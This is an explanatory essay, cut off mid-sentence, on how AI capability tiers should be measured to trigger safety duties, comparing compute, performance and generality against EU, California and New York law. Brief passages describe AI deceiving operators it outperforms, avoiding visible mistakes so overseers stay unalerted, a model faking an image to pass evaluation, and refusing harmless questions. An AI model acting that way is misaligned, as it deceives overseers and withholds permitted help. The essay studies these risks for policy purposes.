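# Which axis should capability tiers measure when they are used to trigger safety duties?

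## What a capability tier is and what makes a good trigger

A capability tier is one of an ordered set of classes into which developers and lawmakers sort artificial intelligence (AI) models or systems. Whoever builds or runs a system in a higher tier has additional safety duties, such as testing it for particular dangers, protecting it against theft or restricting who may use it. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI published schemes of this kind in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that sixteen companies agreed at a 2024 summit in South Korea to state the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The European Union and several American states now also attach legal duties to classes of models.

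Schemes differ in the property, or axis, they use to order systems. Possible axes include how well a system performs, how many kinds of task it covers, how independently it acts, and what it can reach and affect. The choice matters because a system can rank high on one axis and low on another, so a duty tied to the wrong axis burdens harmless systems and misses dangerous ones. For example, a program that designs proteins better than any chemist may be unable to answer an email, and a mediocre assistant may have the passwords to a hospital's records.

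### From measurement to duty

In any tier scheme, someone measures a property of a model or system, and a duty follows if the result crosses a threshold (the point where one tier ends and the next begins). The trigger is the finding or event that activates the duty. Suppose a company decides not to release a model that can talk a biology student through making a dangerous virus until it has blocked such requests and secured the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, which a thief would need to copy. The measurement is a trial with students, the threshold is a success rate the company chose before the trial, and the trigger is a result above that rate.

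Much of the rate's value comes from choosing it beforehand. As Koessler and colleagues observe, a firm that already has a finished model has a strong incentive to argue that the model's risk is acceptable. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting convened by an Oxford institute, makes a similar case for tiers of expected harm. It adds that developers should classify a system repeatedly, starting before training with a forecast of its abilities and continuing until after release. Each classification therefore describes the system as of a particular date.

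The choice of axis also affects whether safeguards can change a model's tier. A filter that refuses questions about viruses doesn't change the model's underlying ability, so the model keeps its tier if tiers measure ability, and the filter is how the developer meets the duty. The same filter may move the system down a tier if tiers measure expected harm.

Such a filter is part of the system, not the model. The system consists of the model, which is the trained network, and its tools, permissions, safeguards and users. The same model can run on a website that only returns text and in a program that sends payments. The EU's AI Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. A test of the model alone, in the developer's laboratory, cannot show what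 a customer will later connect to it.

A model's abilities are also distinct from its permissions. A model that can carry out a week's work unaided may still need its operator's approval for each step, while a much weaker model may be allowed to act unsupervised. People call both ability and permission "autonomy", which causes much confusion because an operator can change a permission in a minute by altering a setting, whereas a developer usually has to train the model further or use more computation for each answer to change an ability.

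### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold by what they measure. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, the number of arithmetical operations used to train the model. A capability threshold is something the model can do. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a maximum increase, in percentage points, in the chance that cybercriminals use the system to cause a given amount of damage.

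Compute, capability and risk differ in how directly they indicate harm. Compute predicts capability because much of the recent progress in AI came from using more of it. Capability predicts risk because a model cannot help with an attack that it does not understand. Both predictions are imprecise. Whether a capable model does harm also depends on how many malicious people can use it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Compute therefore indicates risk only indirectly, through capability, but it is by far the easiest of the three to measure, and risk is the hardest.

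Other industries set limits on risk directly. American aviation guidance allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Such limits have the advantage of using the same units for every danger. A company that sets its capability thresholds by intuition may tolerate far more risk from hacking than from biology without noticing.

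Nobody can yet estimate these numbers for AI with much confidence. There are few past incidents to count, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the attackers. Koessler and colleagues also worry that a company could exploit the uncertainty to produce a low estimate that permits a release. They suggest bringing in outside assessors and splitting each scenario into stages. For a biological attack, one person would estimate how much the model helps with conceiving the attack, another how much it helps with acquiring the material, and so on.

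They therefore use each quantity for a different purpose. Compute is a first filter. Developers can forecast it before training begins and measure it easily, which makes it useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look and some early precautions, such as better security. Capability is the main trigger for further safety measures because it is more closely tied to risk than compute is and easier to evaluate than risk. Risk thresholds help determine where to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator decides how much risk is acceptable, traces the pathways from a model's abilities to the harm, and sets the capability threshold where the estimated risk would exceed the limit. The risk estimate should inform the decision but not determine it on its own.

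The argument for the filter seems sound. The argument for capability as the main trigger rests on a comparison with other triggers, and capability tests have defects too. Caputo and colleagues note that such tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and that they can miss risks from "jagged" profiles, where a model is strong in one area and weak in another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments might pause AI training, makes compute the primary trigger and uses capability tests only to recalibrate the compute threshold, because tests do not address unknown failure modes. This is true, but a count of operations does not reveal unknown dangers either. It only treats every large model as potentially dangerous. Compute may be the right basis for a rule that must stop a training run before there is anything to test, but it is a poor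 basis for deciding which finished model needs a filter on virology.

### The compute figures in law

The EU's AI Act places some general-purpose models in a class "with systemic risk", whose developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. The legal test for the class is "high impact capabilities". The law presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), under the version in force since July 2026, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The European Commission may also designate a model below that figure, and it must amend the figure when technical progress requires. To help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, the Commission's guidelines use at least 10^23 operations and competence across a wide range of tasks as criteria, according to Technology's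 Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The duties have applied since August 2025. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

California set its threshold ten times higher. Its Senate Bill 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heavier duties. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy. New York uses the same two figures in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business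 law* (2026), which rewrites the state's RAISE Act. The governor signed the amendments in March 2026, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but they are not binding until 1 January 2027. Registration for large developers has already opened, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

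The Californian and New York laws come close to the division of labour that Koessler and colleagues proposed. Large developers above the compute threshold must publish a framework that defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The states use compute to decide which developers must have capability thresholds, and let those developers decide where to set them.

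Compute is becoming less useful even as a filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that compute is measurable, known before a model exists and open to outside checks. But the report also lists three weaknesses: different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute, better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed, and compute doesn't measure how a model spreads through the economy. It concludes that compute thresholds, if governments use them at all, may work best as an initial screen that takes little effort.

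A newer difficulty is that models can gain capability from inference, the computation they perform while answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. The second model would fall below both the Californian and European training-compute thresholds, and no existing regime imposes duties based on inference compute.

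Developers can also reuse what others have built. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points to distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and to fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. California and New York count fine-tuning toward the total, but adding 1% to a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would bring it to only 5.05 × 10^25, about half the threshold, however dangerous the model's new skill.

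### Five criteria for a trigger

Lawmakers have begun to specify what they want from a threshold. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon), thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. California's statute requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Together with the objections to compute, these provisions suggest five criteria.

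1. The trigger tracks risk. Systems above the threshold should be more dangerous than systems below it, and few dangerous systems should escape.
2. Someone can measure it. Two competent testers should reach about the same answer, and at least one of them should be able to work outside the company.
3. The answer arrives before the duty must bind. A duty to guard the weights has to begin when the weights come into existence, so a test on the finished model comes late. A duty about release can wait for that test.
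4. It is hard to game. A company that prefers a lower tier should not be able to get one while the danger stays the same.
5. The party under the duty controls it. A developer decides how much compute to use but does not decide which passwords a customer hands over.

The last of these is easy to overlook. Both American statutes define a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A company that only runs somebody else's model is outside that definition, whatever powers it gives the model.

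The criteria also conflict, since a party can usually manipulate whatever it controls. Compute does well on measurement, timing and control but tracks risk poorly. An honest estimate of risk would track risk best, but it does poorly on measurement and is open to gaming because the company often makes the estimate.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Whether an axis tracks risk depends on the kind of risk. In misuse, a person uses the system to do harm. In an accident, nobody intends harm but the system makes a mistake, such as deleting records it was supposed to copy. In loss of control, an AI pursues goals or takes actions that go against what its designers or users intend, and they cannot readily correct or stop it.

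California's definition of catastrophic risk follows roughly these lines. It covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property, and it lists ways a model might cause one: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight; and evading the control of its developer or user. The list clearly includes misuse and loss of control, but accidents fit less well because the listed crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft) generally require intent. It is unclear whether an agent that wiped a hospital's servers by mistake would have done anything on the list.

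The three routes to harm have different requirements. Misuse requires a system that provides something the attacker lacks and can get access to. An accident requires only that a fallible system be connected to something it can damage, so a less capable system may be more dangerous than a more capable one. Loss of control requires a system that can keep acting, and stay out of reach, after people try to intervene. An axis that closely tracks the risk of misuse may therefore be useless for tracking the risk of accidents.

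### Four test cases

Four imaginary cases pull these properties apart, and training compute, the trigger lawmakers already use, gives a first reading on each.

The design tool is superhuman at one biological design task, such as proposing proteins with a chosen effect on human cells, but it cannot do anything else, including hold a conversation or plan an experiment. The danger is that somebody able to make what it designs could misuse it. Probably none of the laws described above would cover it, whatever its compute. The American statutes cover only models designed for generality and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and the EU guidelines give weather models as an example of models likely to fall outside the EU's rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns of this kind of gap, because some systems might be dangerous in certain areas while scoring poorly on general benchmarks.

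The chatbot matches a median skilled adult on most tasks and has no tools. It writes a competent contract or a passable diagnosis, and a person must then act on the text. A compute threshold would not classify such chatbots consistently. One company might reach this level of performance with a very large training run and another with a small run and long reasoning at the time of use, and the law would cover only the first company's product.

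The administrator agent runs on a modest model that cost little to train and would compare poorly with the leading systems. But a company has given it full rights on its servers, where it can delete data, create accounts and change security settings without a person's approval. The obvious danger is an accident, though an intruder who learned to feed it instructions could also misuse it. The model is far below any compute threshold, and the customer made the agent dangerous by giving it this unsupervised access.

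In the two-version release, a developer offers everyone a frontier model with strong safeguards, and offers vetted users, such as security researchers who need to study real attacks, a version with fewer. Both versions have the same weights, and therefore the same training compute and underlying ability, so a compute threshold puts them in the same tier. They differ in who can use them and how much of that ability those users can draw on. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) identifies a general gap in company frameworks and compute laws, which set out what developers must do as capability rises but contain little about who may obtain that capability.

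## Performance: how well a system does compared with people

Performance is how well a system does a task, usually compared with people who have the relevant skill. The best-known scale for it comes from "Position: Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The researchers wrote the paper in 2023 and revised it in September 2025. They wanted a shared vocabulary for comparing models and discussing risk, and they proposed no legal duties. But a lawmaker who wanted to tie duties to performance would probably start with this scale.

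### The grid

Morris and colleagues sort systems by performance and generality. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below date from 2023, and current models do much better than the chatbots in the last column.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
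|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | not applicable | calculator software | online piecework done by people |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
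| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

From Level 2 upward, a system is compared with adults who already have the skill. Its English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English, so the 50th percentile is a higher standard than it would be if all adults were included.

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks. In 2023 the leading chatbots wrote short essays at Level 2 but did mathematics and most other tasks at Level 1, so Morris and colleagues put them at Level 1 overall. Under this rule, a system that found software flaws better than any human but did most other work like an untrained beginner would also be at Level 1 overall. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish the whole mixture of levels, which would help, but a trigger that used only the overall level would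 not account for the skill that made the system dangerous. *Defining AI Agents* reports a separate criticism from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the grid makes generality a yes-or-no property.

The grid is based on six principles. A definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, regardless of mechanism, so consciousness is irrelevant. It should cover both performance and generality. It should include cognitive tasks, and metacognitive ones such as knowing when to ask for help, but not require physical ones. It should rate a system's potential, whether or not the system has been deployed. The tests should resemble tasks that people value in real life. The definition should also mark stages on the path to AGI, an idea that Morris and colleagues took from the levels of driving automation.

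### What the grid leaves open

Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass, or whether some are compulsory. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people also perform unevenly across tasks. They also leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools. They say, for example, that comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids would not be very informative, because real drivers have them.

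These gaps matter little in a vocabulary for researchers, but under a law, two competent testers with different task lists could put the same model in different tiers, only one of which might carry a particular duty. The question about tools is also getting harder as skilled people come to rely on AI. If the people in the comparison could use the model under test, it could never reach Level 5, because any of them could hand in the model's own answer.

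Later proposals fill the gaps in different ways. Three of the original researchers also worked on *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which proposes testing ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. It would compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and give people and machines the same tools. It would report a percentile for each faculty but no overall level. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult" as the standard and produces a single score, which was 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5.

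*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. A regulator could answer this by naming a comparison group, but a system's tier would then depend heavily on that choice. For example, a chatbot that drafts contracts as well as the median lawyer is at the 50th percentile of people with the skill, but close to the top of a sample of ordinary adults, most of whom have never drafted a contract.

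### Potential and deployment

Under the fourth principle, a system is rated at the highest level it can reach, even if nobody ever uses it at that level. For example, Morris and colleagues estimated that the image generator DALL-E 2 had the potential to perform at the Expert level, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work.

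Rating a model's potential has clear advantages when the tier triggers safety duties. The developer can run the test before release, in time to prepare safeguards. The developer also cannot get a lower tier by shipping a clumsy interface. Someone who steals the weights gets the model's potential without any limits the developer built into the product.

Potential is a difficult basis for a law because it depends on the software around the model. Burnell and colleagues argue that testers should evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, because the core model is becoming impractical to isolate and would not behave the same way alone. They admit that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on that software, as if a person became more intelligent on picking up a calculator. A model could therefore move up a level a year after release, with its weights unchanged, because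 somebody wrote better software for it. Such a law would need to specify the tools used in the test and require a new test when better tools appeared.

Potential is also the wrong quantity for some risks. A hospital is harmed by the errors its installed system makes when its own staff use it through the interface they have. Burnell and colleagues say that tests of ability cannot replace tests in the intended setting. They also want tests of propensities, meaning what a system tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks.

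### Does better performance mean more risk?

The case for performance as a trigger has four premises.

1. Severe harm takes skill. Making a pathogen or breaking into a power grid is difficult.
2. Few people have the skill, and most of those who do have no wish to use it for harm. A system that performs like an expert offers the skill to anyone with access.
3. Performance on ordinary tasks predicts performance on harmful ones, because most dangerous skills have legitimate uses too.
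4. People cannot easily supervise a system that outperforms them. It may deceive them, or make mistakes that they are unable to recognise.

If all four hold, a higher level of performance means a more dangerous system.

The first premise holds for deliberate harm but not for accidents, since a system needs no skill to delete a database by mistake. The second seems sound, although it concerns who can use a system as much as how good the system is. The third is plausible for general models but fails for narrow ones, since Stockfish beats every human at chess and is not dangerous. Even for general models, the order in which skills arrive may matter. Morris and colleagues worry about a system that acquires strong chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. They also accept something like the fourth premise, and expect the most extreme risks to emerge mainly at Levels 4 and 5, where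 a system pursuing a badly specified goal might deceive the operators it outperforms.

But they think some risks fall as systems reach higher levels, while others rise. A general system at the Expert level probably reduces the risk of botched tasks that comes with Levels 1 and 2, but it adds the risk of widespread job losses. Below Expert, they expect danger to come more from how people use the system. A rule that only adds duties at higher levels doesn't account for the risks that fall.

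The reduction in botched tasks may also be smaller than it looks, because people give more work to a system they trust. Suppose a firm gives an assistant 1,000 tasks a month and it fails at 2% of them, or 20. A better assistant fails at 1%, so the firm gives it 5,000 tasks a month, and it fails at 50. Staff who have stopped checking the work will probably catch fewer of these failures.

### The best attempt and the reliable one

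So far "performance" has meant a single number, but a model that answers the same question twice may get it right only once. The number could be its best result over many attempts or the result that users can rely on every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the two in *Humanity's First Exam*. They note that AI has recently helped with some of the hardest problems in mathematics, yet in their tests, models from several companies failed to count how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them.

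The exam has 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in 136 families of four close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times. The usual score is the share of answers that are right. The stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four variants in a family correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total. Inconsistency lowers this score sharply. A model that is right on five of its six tries at a question gets 83% on the usual measure. But only five of the 15 ways to pick four of those six tries avoid the wrong answer, so its chance of four correct answers on that question is 33%.

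The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. On the strict measure, they scored 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of about 86%. Each of the five could get at least one answer right in every family, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether. Small differences between models on a single try also grew on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure, partly because it refused some harmless questions.

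These figures exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. There is also no human figure to compare with the 86%. One person working alone got 90.8% of the original questions right, but nobody answered the same question repeatedly or attempted the variants. So nobody can yet say what percentile of people a model's reliability reaches, which a grid built on percentiles would require.

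Misuse depends mostly on the best attempt, because an attacker can try many times and keep what works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that produces a working cyberattack 5% of the time has a 92% chance of producing at least one over 50 attempts.

Accidents depend on the level a system reaches reliably. The same formula applies, with *p* as the chance of an error per action. An agent that gets 99.9% of its actions right has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 1,000 actions. If that mistake deletes the only copy of a file, the user cannot undo it by discarding the attempt.

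Both calculations are rough because real attempts are not independent. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Repeating the attempt doesn't help an attacker whose model always fails at the same step. Testers are also more likely to find such a failure before release than an occasional one, which may not show up until the system is in use. Attackers must also be able to recognise a success. A hacker usually learns at once whether an attack worked, but someone trying to grow a virus might spend weeks and a lot of money on each test, which makes a large number of mediocre suggestions much less useful.

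Loss of control probably requires both kinds of performance. A system would need high peak performance to find a way around its operators, and it would need to be reliable because one visible mistake might alert them.

A single set of tiers in which each tier adds duties to the one below cannot suit both misuse and accidents. Duties against misuse, such as blocking dangerous requests and securing the weights, should begin when a model's best attempts become good enough to help an attacker, and should grow as performance rises. Duties against accidents, such as requiring a person's approval or keeping backups, are most needed when reliability is low, so they should shrink as performance rises.

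### How quickly models overtake a fixed level

Even a well-chosen threshold may not stay useful for long. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including animations, architectural drawings and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the original brief and files, and three evaluators compared its work with the professional's. The agent passed if most of them thought a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects.

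The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the best score by mid-2026 was 15.8%, from Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the model of that name and 17.9% for its immediate predecessor. If a regulator had set a threshold of 10% in October 2025, four times the best score at the time, a model would have passed it in less than a year. A threshold of 40% would have lasted thirteen months. A yearly review of definitions, such as California's, is slow by comparison. Safeguards can also take months to build, so a duty that started only when a model crossed the threshold might come too late for that model.

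Better models account for only part of the rise. For its mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise the work, with a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. This is sensible if the aim is to measure potential. But a developer who wanted a low score could get one by testing with poor tools and a small budget, so a legal threshold would have to specify the test conditions.

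Reliable testing is also expensive, because it needs trained people and the right software. The Center built an automated judge and tuned it until it matched human evaluators on older models. The judge then passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while human evaluators passed it on about 6%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and an evaluator had to open the 3D model to find that the underlying design was crude. Human evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time in the original study, so their measurements can be consistent.

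The 41.3% does not reliably place Fable 5.2 at a level on the grid, because a different selection of work could easily give a different result. If the freelancers were about average for their trades, Fable 5.2 was Competent or better on two-fifths of these projects, which is short of the "most tasks" that Level 2 requires. But the index leaves out jobs that involve talking to a client or working in a team. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the index's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean AI could do a whole profession.

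The two tests also rank models differently. Fable 5.2 led Anthropic's comparison on the Remote Labor Index, with almost twice the score of GPT-6 Astra, but it scored 73.7% on the strict measure in Humanity's First Exam, where GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4%. The tasks differ too much for this to be a clean comparison of peak and reliable performance, but a regulator's choice of test could still change which model goes in the higher tier.

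Both sets of results cast doubt on using human performance as the measure. A percentile scale is easiest to interpret if tasks that are hard for people are also hard for machines. Kelly and colleagues found the opposite tendency across their question categories. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models struggled with counting objects, which people found easy. On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall on tasks that had taken a professional longer. A system's matching the median expert at one task is therefore weaker evidence than one might expect of how it will do at another, including a harmful one.

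### The four test cases on this axis

The design tool is at Level 5 in the narrow column, alongside AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A trigger based on performance alone would cover the tool, which the compute laws probably would not, but it would also cover the chess engine Stockfish. Performance shows only that the tool is better than any human at some task, so a regulator still has to ask which task. A trigger that used only the general column would miss the tool.

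The chatbot fits the definition of Level 2 in the general column almost exactly. It would get the same level whether its developer had used a huge training run or a small one, which is an improvement on compute. But the level is a weak indicator of its danger. For misuse, the danger depends on the handful of tasks at which the chatbot is far better than its overall level, and the rule about minimum performance removes that information. Its occasional errors matter less than an agent's would, because a person reads the text before acting on it and may notice them.

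Performance is the least suitable measure for the administrator agent. The agent's modest model would probably be at Level 1, or at Level 2 for a few routine jobs, so the agent would have the lightest duties of the four systems even though it could already wipe a company's servers. If the company only replaced the model with a more reliable one, the agent would move up a tier even though it would be less likely to delete something by mistake.

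In the two-version release, the versions' tiers depend on whether the scale measures potential or deployment. Both versions have the same potential, so rating potential puts them at the same level. Testing each version as users receive it would separate them, since the public version would refuse many biology and hacking tasks and score badly on them. Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted users is an example. Fable's safeguards pass many questions on these subjects to weaker models, and Anthropic's published comparison reports its cybersecurity results for Mythos. Rating potential is right for deciding how well to guard the weights, because a thief gets the model without the safeguards. To decide who may use which version, a regulator would also need the deployed scores and would have to check that the safeguards that lower the public version's score work.

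## Generality: how many kinds of task a system can do

Generality is the range of tasks a system can do at a given standard. A system can do many kinds of task without doing any of them especially well. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that a general-purpose model need not be near the state of the art, because generality concerns the range of its tasks, not how it compares with its contemporaries. The Levels of AGI grid has only two columns, narrow and general, so a tier scheme based on breadth would need a finer scale.

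The number of tasks a system can do, the obvious measure of generality, depends on how finely the tasks are described. A language model can be described as doing thousands of things, including translation and tutoring, or just one, predicting the next piece of text. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) notes that with broad enough descriptions, basic software such as encryption would seem more "general-purpose" than systems people normally call general.

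### Separating breadth from average success

An average score does not measure breadth either, because two systems can get the same average in very different ways. Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, deal with this by plotting success against difficulty. In their toy world, an agent on a grid of squares has a limited number of steps to reach a goal, and some squares are pits that it can't leave. The difficulty of a grid depends on how often an agent that moves at random would succeed:

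difficulty = 1 − P(random agent reaches the goal)

If the random agent succeeds 20% of the time, the difficulty is 0.8. The next step is to find the tested agent's success rate on grids of each difficulty *h* separately:

*S*(*h*) = P(tested agent reaches the goal | difficulty = *h*)

The graph of *S*(*h*) is the agent's characteristic curve. Capability is the area under the curve, and generality is how steeply the curve falls.

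A small example shows why a steeper fall means more generality. Suppose there are 400 grids, 100 at each of four difficulties. A short-range agent reaches every goal close to its starting square and no others. An upper-half agent, trained on grids with goals near the top, reaches every goal in the upper half of the grid and none in the lower half. Half the goals at each difficulty are in the upper half.

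| Difficulty | Short-range agent's success | Upper-half agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

The agents have the same average and area under their curves. But the short-range agent can do every easy task and fails only when tasks become too hard, while the upper-half agent fails half of even the easiest tasks because they are of a kind it can't do. The short-range agent is therefore more general, and its curve is the one that drops sharply.

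The averages also depend on which tasks the tester includes. Adding 400 grids of difficulty 0.8 would lower the short-range agent's average to 25%, while adding 400 of difficulty 0.2 instead would raise it to 75%. The upper-half agent would stay at 50% in both cases, so a tester could make either agent look better without changing either curve.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo also measure control, meaning how deliberately an agent acts, not how well people can control it. They use entropy to measure how spread out the agent's likely visits to squares are, and subtract it from the maximum possible entropy. They then average the result over grids where the agent usually succeeds. An agent that wanders instead of going straight to the goal has low control and is more likely to fall into a pit. High control is reassuring only if the agent's goal is acceptable.

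This method is better than taking an average, but it doesn't specify which tasks a regulator should test. If every task in the test were a chess problem, Stockfish might look perfectly general. Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that their measure does not capture success across very different areas. A trigger based only on steepness would also place an agent in a high tier if it could do all the very easiest tasks and nothing else. A usable trigger would need a varied set of tasks and a minimum level of capability.

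### "Significant generality" in EU law

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. It doesn't specify how much generality is significant. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say a precise list of the required tasks is not feasible. Their indicative criterion combines a threshold of 10^23 training operations with the ability to generate language or turn text into images or video.

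The compute figure is roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions, reports that the draft suggested a threshold of 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smaller models it had used as examples, which universities and non-profits had trained for research, did not represent the models the law should cover.

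The criterion allows exceptions in both directions. A model that transcribes speech and took 10^24 operations to train meets it, because the model produces text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A model below the compute figure is general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks. A developer with an unusual model therefore still has to judge its breadth, and Technology's Legal Edge notes that "significant generality" remains undefined. The guidelines are not binding, so the final interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice.

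Most of the duties that come with general-purpose status concern information. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The Act's "systemic risk" class, which has heavier duties, includes only general-purpose models, so the Commission cannot put a narrow model in it, however dangerous. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

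*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more direct test. The study, written for the Commission's research service, does not represent the Commission's position. It reduces 14 cognitive abilities to four domains: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Testers would measure a model in each domain, with human performance as a reference, and combine the results.

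They set no pass mark and consider several ways of combining the scores, which can give very different results. Suppose a model scores 90 in three domains and 10 in the fourth. Its arithmetic mean is 70, its geometric mean (the fourth root of the product of the scores) is 52, and its harmonic mean, which gives even more weight to low scores, is 30. With a pass mark of 60, the model would count as general-purpose only under the arithmetic mean.

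### Scoring breadth across cognitive domains

The same difficulty affects scores for AGI. *A Definition of AGI*, whose lead author is Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, gives each of ten domains 10% of the total score. The domains come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's results on different cognitive tests correlate.

| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
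|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These scores are too old to show what current models can do, but they illustrate the method. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores because the total could be misleading. Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but would be severely limited because it can't store any long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) likewise objects that with an arithmetic mean, strength in one domain can hide having no ability in another. A geometric mean would give GPT-5 zero, because one of its ten scores is zero.

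The choice of domains matters as much as the average. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half the total weight to sensing and movement. On that scale, a program with perfect cognitive scores and no sensory or motor ability would get 50%.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes two further objections to the ten-domain score. Equal weights ignore the fact that some abilities support many others, and a single day's test can't distinguish a lasting ability from one that disappears when conditions change. Reynolds therefore proposes unequal weights and three measures of stability, each from 0 to 1:

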